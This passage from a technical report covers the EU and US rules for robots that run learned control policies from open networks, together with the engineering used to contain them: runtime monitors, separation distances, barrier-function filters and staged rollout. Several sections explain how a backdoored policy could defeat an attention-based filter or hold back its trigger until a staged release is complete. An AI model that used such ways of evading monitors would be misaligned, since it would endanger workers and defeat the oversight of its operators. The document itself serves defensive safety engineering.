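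In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published by Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to these changes. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, does not brake and leaves no record of why. The Confederation fears that machinery will have no equivalent rules for AI until August 2028, and that a narrower definition of safety components could exclude such braking systems altogether. It notes that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

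The worry about the definition is reasonable, because the definition gives sellers a reason to describe a safety feature as a convenience. The claim of a two-year gap is weaker, because the general postponement would have delayed the AI Act's rules for products until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed under that law. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires records of the safety decisions made by learning systems, though it has no detailed rules on training data. The greater uncertainty is whether the Commission will finish the new requirements on time and carry over all of the old protection.

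The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most products that contain software and can connect to other devices. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to keep a list of the software components in each product and fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. Since September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. An open network may supply a corrected policy within days, but the manufacturer still has to verify that it removes the fault without adding another.

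### Drones and the United States

The Machinery Regulation generally excludes aircraft but covers machinery mounted on them. A robot arm attached to a drone could therefore fall under the regulation, while the policy that flies the drone falls under European aviation law. This means a buyer of Swarm's policies cannot use a machinery certificate as permission to fly. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further aviation rules.

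The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, according to Mondaq's *Compliance And Enforcement In Global AI Regulation*. General workplace law still applies to robots, so employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces rules on guarding machines but has no detailed standard for robots. Robot makers usually follow ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218. This standard is mostly voluntary, but an employer that ignores it may have to explain why after an accident.

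### What an open network can supply

Open networks produce more records than many commercial software suppliers show their customers, but these records answer only some of an assessor's questions.

| Requirement | What an open network can supply | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis for a stated use | Thousands of public tests and a list of known failures | Knowledge of the buyer's site and the people in it |
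| Safety functions with a required reliability | Repeatable scores for a frozen policy | Design evidence, or enough hours on one version |
| Identified software | A hash of every submitted policy | A version that stays in use for long |
| Protection against tampering | Hashes that reveal changes after submission | Evidence that the contributor planted nothing beforehand |
| Known origin of training data | Hashes and records, if the network supplies the data | Any check on data that contributors keep private |
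| Records for investigating accidents | Test logs, and replay of a policy's decisions | Sensor logs from the buyer's robot |
| Independent assessment | Many testers with access to the policy | A qualified assessor with no stake in the result |
| Control of changes | A complete history of submissions and scores | An explanation of what changed and which hazards it affects |
| Correction and recall | A replacement policy within days | A list of users, and someone with a duty to warn them |
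| A responsible manufacturer | The contributor's account or wallet | A legal person with an address |

A buyer can fill some of these gaps by recording the robot's sensor readings, keeping one version of the policy in use for longer, and hiring an assessor and showing them the network's logs. The origin of private training data is much harder to establish afterwards, because only the contributor knows it and the contributor may be anonymous.

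A company can also take on the missing responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can market a product under its own name even if others designed it. A robot company could therefore adopt a control policy from an open network, much as it buys motors from a supplier. It would then have to provide the evidence that the network lacks and answer regulators' questions itself, rather than refer them to an anonymous contributor.

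Selling the robot without the policy would not avoid this duty, because the law also treats a robot as machinery if it lacks only the software for the use its manufacturer foresees.

### Does openness make a policy safer?

The argument for openness is that buyers and researchers can examine the policy themselves. A closed supplier may offer a certificate and a summary of its tests, which the buyer has to take on trust. With open parameters, an outside researcher can look for triggers, repeat the supplier's tests and design new ones. If a better detection method appears later, anyone can apply it to policies already in use.

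Open parameters are especially useful after an accident. If the arm hits a worker, an investigator can run the policy with the matching hash on the recorded sensor readings and see which command it produces. The investigator can then change one detail, such as the colour of the worker's jacket, and run the policy again. Other warehouses that use the same policy can add the scene to their own tests.

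These benefits depend on someone scrutinising the open policies, and the operator has to provide the money and time for that. A network that pays only for high scores gives contributors no reason to look for rare dangers in a rival's policy, and validators may all run the same test. Attackers can also study the open parameters to find scenes that make a policy fail.

Frequent anonymous changes are a more serious problem, because a safety case applies to a particular system. After a small change to ordinary software, an engineer can often trace the effects and repeat only some of the tests. But when a network replaces one contributor's policy with another's, every parameter may be different, so the engineer can't assume that the new policy handles any situation as the old one did, even if it scores higher.

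Anonymity makes this worse because the engineer cannot ask the contributor which data they used or why the policy slows down near shiny surfaces. The scores don't provide this information either. The engineer could repeat all the tests for each new policy, but a week is far too short to do that for level d.

Whether openness outweighs these problems depends on the policy's role. Open parameters and repeatable tests do not supply the missing evidence for a policy that must protect people by itself. If other parts of the robot protect people, engineers can base the safety case on those parts, and openness then helps them choose a policy that works well.

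### A new policy every week

Suppose the warehouse removes the scanner and relies on the policy to detect workers. A week has 168 hours, so almost 18,000 arms would have to run day and night without a dangerous failure to collect three million hours before the next replacement. A company with 50 arms would collect 8,400 hours. Even if no dangerous failures occurred, the 95% upper limit would be about 357 per million hours, far above the limit of one for level d. The company would have to start again when it installed the next winner.

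The warehouse could not add up the operating hours of successive policies, because a good record for one contributor's policy is little evidence about another's. The policy would also use machine learning for a safety function, so on the broad reading of the law, a notified body would have to assess it. Repeating that assessment every week is hardly realistic. The warehouse should not use the policy in this way, however well it scores.

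Suppose the scanner, the stop and the limits on speed and force work without the policy, and a policy update cannot change them. The manufacturer then has to show that the robot is acceptably safe whatever the policy commands within those limits. If that argument holds, it does not have to be rewritten every week, because it does not depend on which commands the policy gives.

Stopping the arm does not remove every hazard. A bad policy could stack a pallet so poorly that it collapses on a worker several minutes later, even if the scanner and the stop work. It could also open the gripper while the arm holds a heavy parcel. The manufacturer therefore needs other measures, such as a check that the pallet is stable before a worker can reach it, and a barrier that catches falling parcels.

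The Machinery Regulation allows for planned updates. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A manufacturer could plan for a new policy each week within fixed limits and describe the process in its technical documents.

If the warehouse instead installed an unplanned policy that moved the arm much faster, the arm might need an extra protective device and changes to its safety controls. In that case, the warehouse would legally become the manufacturer of the modified machine, with a manufacturer's duties. Warehouse staff should therefore not be able to install a policy straight from the network.

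In a sensible procedure, the manufacturer would first freeze a copy of the winning policy and record its hash. It would test the copy on the warehouse's own parcels and layouts, including scenes that caused trouble before, then run it on one arm behind a fence. A named engineer would approve it for the other arms and keep the previous version ready. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. The manufacturer would be wise to keep the same records for the policy, which would mean about 260 versions in that time.

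Replacing the policy less often would help only if the manufacturer used the extra time for testing. Suppose each new policy has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault that the tests miss. With 52 policies a year, the chance of installing at least one faulty policy is 41%, compared with 4% for four policies a year. But each faulty policy would stay in use for 13 weeks instead of one, so the arms would spend an average of 1% of their time under a faulty policy either way. Twelve weeks of trials behind the fence before each release would reduce the chance that a faulty policy reaches workers.

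The warehouse might lose some speed by waiting three months for a better policy. It could still install the weekly winner on the fenced arm, collect its failures and send them back to the network as new test cases. The other arms would keep the approved version until the manufacturer finished assessing its replacement.

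## Limiting what an untrusted controller can make a robot do

The warehouse's separate scanner, stop and speed limits follow the "Simplex architecture", which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In this design, a complex controller does the work, and a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over if the complex one misbehaves. It was meant for upgrading control systems while they run, which is close to what the warehouse does with its weekly winner.

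### How a monitor takes over

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies this idea to aircraft, especially drones. ASTM is an American standards organisation. While drafting the current edition, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, described its parts and how they work together. The parts repeat these steps many times a second:

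1. An input manager checks the sensor data for errors and contradictions before the other safety parts use them.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, and sometimes the policy's commands, with a trigger threshold.
3. If the behaviour is within the threshold, a switch passes the policy's commands to the motors.
4. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and the switch passes that function's commands to the motors instead.
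5. The monitor may return control to the policy once the aircraft is well within its limits again.

The threshold has to leave the recovery function enough distance to act. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. The monitor and switch need half a second to react, and the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it travels 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking. With another 5 metres allowed for position errors, the monitor has to take over at least 22.5 metres before the boundary. If the monitor returned control at the same distance, the policy could fly the drone straight back and trigger another takeover, so the monitor should wait until the drone is, say, 40 metres from the boundary.

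The recovery function depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop, and a drone can hover or land. In one example in F3269, a simpler control function takes over if an aircraft's learning autopilot misbehaves, and the pilot can disengage both. In another, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before it reaches a populated area.

Designers also have to check what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. Every condition in which the policy may operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition. The safety parts need the same level of assurance that the policy would have needed without them, but they are simple enough to reach it.

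Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. The architecture can do so only for hazards that someone has listed and that a monitor can detect in time.

### Speed, force and distance

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways to protect people who share a workspace with an industrial robot. The robot can stop while someone is nearby, move only when a person guides it by hand, keep a minimum distance, or limit its speed and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. These limits belong in a safety controller that the policy cannot change, and that controller must be as reliable as the hazard requires.

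The third method, speed and separation monitoring, is the subject of Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. The minimum distance is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person walks before the robot stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is how far a person can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

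Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. The three allowances add up to 0.2 metres. The person walks for 0.4 seconds in total, so

$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 \text{ metres}$$

Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the arm are both still moving.

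| Reaction time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.09 metres |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.35 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.13 metres |
| 1.0 second | 3.43 metres |

This calculation has to use the worst-case reaction time, not the average. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used a camera and neural networks to locate people near a robot arm. The delay was longest when an event occurred just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of the processing twice. A system that takes 0.25 seconds to process a picture may therefore need nearly 0.5 seconds to react.

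The distances in the table also depend on the assumed walking speed. Bricher and Müller use 1.6 metres per second if the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 if they are closer. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, also uses 2.0 metres per second in some cases, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. At that speed, the first distance in the table would be 1.25 metres.

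Slowing the robot is often more practical than keeping people further away. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, people need to be only 0.51 metres away. Bricher and Müller's system slows the arm as a person approaches, so that a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest part of the body. This shortened the arm's work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

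### Correcting a command instead of stopping

A switch either accepts the policy's command or replaces it. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. They then allow only commands $u$ that satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may continue. At the limit $h$ is zero, so the robot may not go any further.

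Suppose an arm moves straight towards a shelf and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If $d$ is the distance to the shelf, then $h = d - 0.5$. Since $h$ falls at the arm's speed $v$, the condition with $\alpha = 2$ per second becomes

$$v \le 2\,(d - 0.5)$$

The arm may move at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the shelf, but at no more than 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second at both distances, the filter leaves the first command unchanged and reduces the second to 0.2. In general, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's, so the robot keeps working whenever it can do so safely.

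A moving person makes this harder. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm's speed limit falls by the same amount. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the arm may still advance at 0.4 metres per second. At 1 metre, the limit is −0.6 metres per second, so the arm has to back away. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, the filter has no permitted command and must hand over to a recovery function.

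The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the filter has complete and accurate position data and that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Real sensors and motors are imperfect, so engineers have to measure how well the filter works in practice.

### Results with learned policies

Several studies have tested such filters on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) surrounds the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around the hazard, such as a bottle. If somebody moves the bottle, the system tracks it with a camera. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Both studies also tested AEGIS, a 2025 filter that protects only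 the robot's hand.

| Filter and test | Episodes with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulated moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| AEGIS in the same simulation | 65.6% → 35.7% | 62.9% → 62.6% |
| Agarwal, real arm, 16 episodes each | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
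| AEGIS in the same simulation | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% |

The two studies used different scenes and counted collisions differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In Agarwal's simulations, for example, moving the hazard by one millimetre counted as a collision. When only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the filter reduced the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

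Filtering didn't always lower the completion rate, because a collision can itself ruin a task. But Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0% in one group of tests, in which the robot had to pick up different objects. Sometimes the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter stopped it from touching. Policies plan their movements without information about the filter's corrections, so they may not try another route.

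There is much less evidence from real robots. Agarwal's filter had three contacts in 16 episodes, so its true contact rate could be as high as about 42% at 95% confidence. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a real arm avoiding clutter, a ball and a person, but did not report how many trials they ran, so no rate can be calculated.

Out-of-date information explains some of the remaining collisions. In simulations where the hazard moved 30 centimetres, Agarwal found a collision rate of 46.0% without a filter and 30.3% with a filter that assumed the hazard had stayed where it was. A filter that tracked the hazard reduced the rate to 22.4%. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and position reduced it only to 18.4%, so better cameras alone would not have eliminated the collisions. In six of 624 episodes, the system misidentified the hazard and protected a different object.

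Some researchers train the filter to enforce rules that are hard to write as distances. The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) take their rules from written language, and they reduced collisions compared with an unfiltered policy. But collision rates on two tasks were still between 46% and 72% when the filters worked from camera images. A learned filter is also as hard to assess as a learned policy.

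None of these filters is nearly reliable enough to protect people in the warehouse. They are best used to prevent damage and unnecessary stops, while a separate scanner and stop function protect the workers.

### Machines that cannot simply switch off

If a drone loses power 20 metres up, it hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 kilometres per hour. A walking robot that loses power may fall on the person it was meant to avoid. The recovery function for these machines therefore has to keep the motors running until the robot has landed or reached a stable position.

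Recovering control from a policy is easier if the policy controls only part of the machine. Swarm's current policies choose a direction, a speed and a turn, so a separate flight controller can keep the drone level even after a monitor disconnects the policy. If a policy controlled every rotor or leg joint, the recovery function would have to take over a machine that might already be tumbling. A manufacturer should therefore accept only high-level commands from a stranger's policy and assess the flight or balance controller separately.

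Landing has its own hazards. A drone shouldn't land on a motorway, but if its battery is almost empty, it can't fly far to find a safer place. The coverage rule applies here too, so the monitor has to keep the drone out of any area from which it can't reach a safe landing place.

A walking robot also needs more space. If it walks at 1.0 metre per second and needs two seconds to stop in a stable position, it travels another metre while stopping. With the same reaction time and allowances as the arm, it needs 4.66 metres, plus its own height if it might fall. In a narrow aisle, it would have to walk much more slowly or wait until the aisle is empty.

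Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots at industrial sites. ISO, the international standards body, explains in its proposal for a new standard that its standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

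In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a robot to it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That timetable points to publication in about mid-2028. The German standards body, DIN, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the ISO standard as a European standard.

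Even the finished standard will leave out flying robots and places open to the public, so it will not cover Swarm's drones or a humanoid in a care home. A second part, on installing these robots at a site, is still to come. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, compared with about 2,500 in 2024. Buyers of these humanoids will have to rely on a safety case for the particular robot and site.

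### A monitor with the same faulty camera

In Agarwal's test on a real arm, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. Dirt on the lens that hid a bottle from the policy would also hide it from the filter.

If the policy and the monitor both depend on a camera that fails to show a person on one approach in 1,000, both will miss the person at that rate. If the monitor instead uses a laser scanner that misses one person in 10,000, and the two sensors fail independently, both will miss the person only once in ten million approaches. Dust or smoke can affect both sensors, so the real benefit is smaller. The monitor should also treat missing, frozen or contradictory readings as a reason to stop the robot.

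A filter can also depend on the policy it is checking. A robot has to touch the object it is picking up, so the filter must leave that object out of its list of obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the object from the policy's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image influence its actions. This avoids running another model, but it is a poor choice for an untrusted policy. If the policy contains a backdoor, its attention may single out something the robot should avoid, and the filter would then stop keeping the robot away from it. Wilkinson and colleagues instead took the target from the task description and located it with a separate detector.

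The monitor also needs a safe response when it cannot find a permitted command. In Agarwal's current version, the robot then carries out the policy's original command and records the event. That is acceptable in an experiment with a bottle, but with people nearby the robot would have to stop or hand control to another recovery function.

### Harm within every speed and force limit

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where one resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath and another wants water to take with her pills. The robot could scald the first resident without moving fast or pressing hard, and it could gently hand the second somebody else's medicine. A monitor that checks only distance, speed and force would not detect either harm.

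Each of these hazards needs its own limit, outside the policy. A valve can keep the bath water below a safe temperature whatever the robot does with the tap. For medicine, a locked cabinet could open only the compartment holding the medicine prescribed for that resident at that hour. In case someone had put a box in the wrong compartment, a scanner could compare its label with the resident's wristband before the robot lets go of it.

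These checks work because somebody can specify the right answer in advance. If a resident has just been sick or says she has already taken her pills, a nurse has to decide what the robot should do, because the prescription alone isn't enough to go on. Stopping is not always safe either, because a robot that stops in the corridor may leave a resident without medicine she urgently needs. The recovery function in that case is a call to a member of staff, which works only if someone is on duty to answer.

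Learned filters cannot yet replace such specific checks. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* also tested rules about the order in which a robot must do things. Working from camera images, the filtered robots followed the required order in 50% to 80% of trials. An operator should not use a stranger's policy for tasks in which a wrong choice could seriously hurt someone and neither a simple device nor a person can catch the mistake.

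### Introducing a new version

ASTM's 2021 edition allows manufacturers to upgrade the untrusted part of an aircraft after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The warehouse can follow the same principle as long as the monitor and its limits stay the same. Each new policy should then pass through five stages:

1. **Isolated bench test.** The policy runs on a separate computer that is not connected to any motors. Engineers feed it recorded sensor readings, check that every command arrives on time and compare its commands with the previous version's. They also test the monitor with a program that deliberately commands the worst movements it can, such as full speed towards a person.
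2. **Fenced trial.** One arm runs the policy at full speed with nobody inside the fence. Engineers move a dummy into its path and measure the gap left after the arm has stopped, as in COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021). They repeat this for different obstacles, because the gap can vary with an obstacle's size. They also count how often the monitor intervenes.
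3. **Limited speed.** The arm works near people at no more than 0.25 metres per second. The safety controller enforces this limit, and the scanner and the stop remain active.
4. **Staged release.** The manufacturer installs the policy on a few arms first, then on more if the number of interventions stays low.
5. **Rollback.** Every arm keeps the previous approved version, and the manufacturer decides in advance what will trigger a return to it, such as any contact with a person or twice the usual number of interventions.

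The fourth stage limits how many arms a fault can affect before anyone notices it. Suppose the monitor has to stop a new policy from making a dangerous movement once in every 1,000 hours of operation, on average. If the warehouse installed the policy on all 50 arms at once, the monitor would have to stop about eight such movements in the first week. If the warehouse ran it on two arms in the first week and ten in the second, the monitor would have to stop about two over both weeks, and there would be an 87% chance of seeing at least one before the other arms received the policy.

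A staged release is much less useful against a backdoor, because an attacker can wait until every arm has the policy before using the trigger. The monitor's limits therefore have to stay in force after the release is complete.

Rollback can also fail if the previous version has the same fault, such as a backdoor that the new version inherited. The manufacturer should keep a simple hand-written controller as a second fallback, even if it stacks pallets more slowly. It should also practise switching controllers beforehand, and allow a switch only once the arm has stopped or, for a drone, once it has landed.
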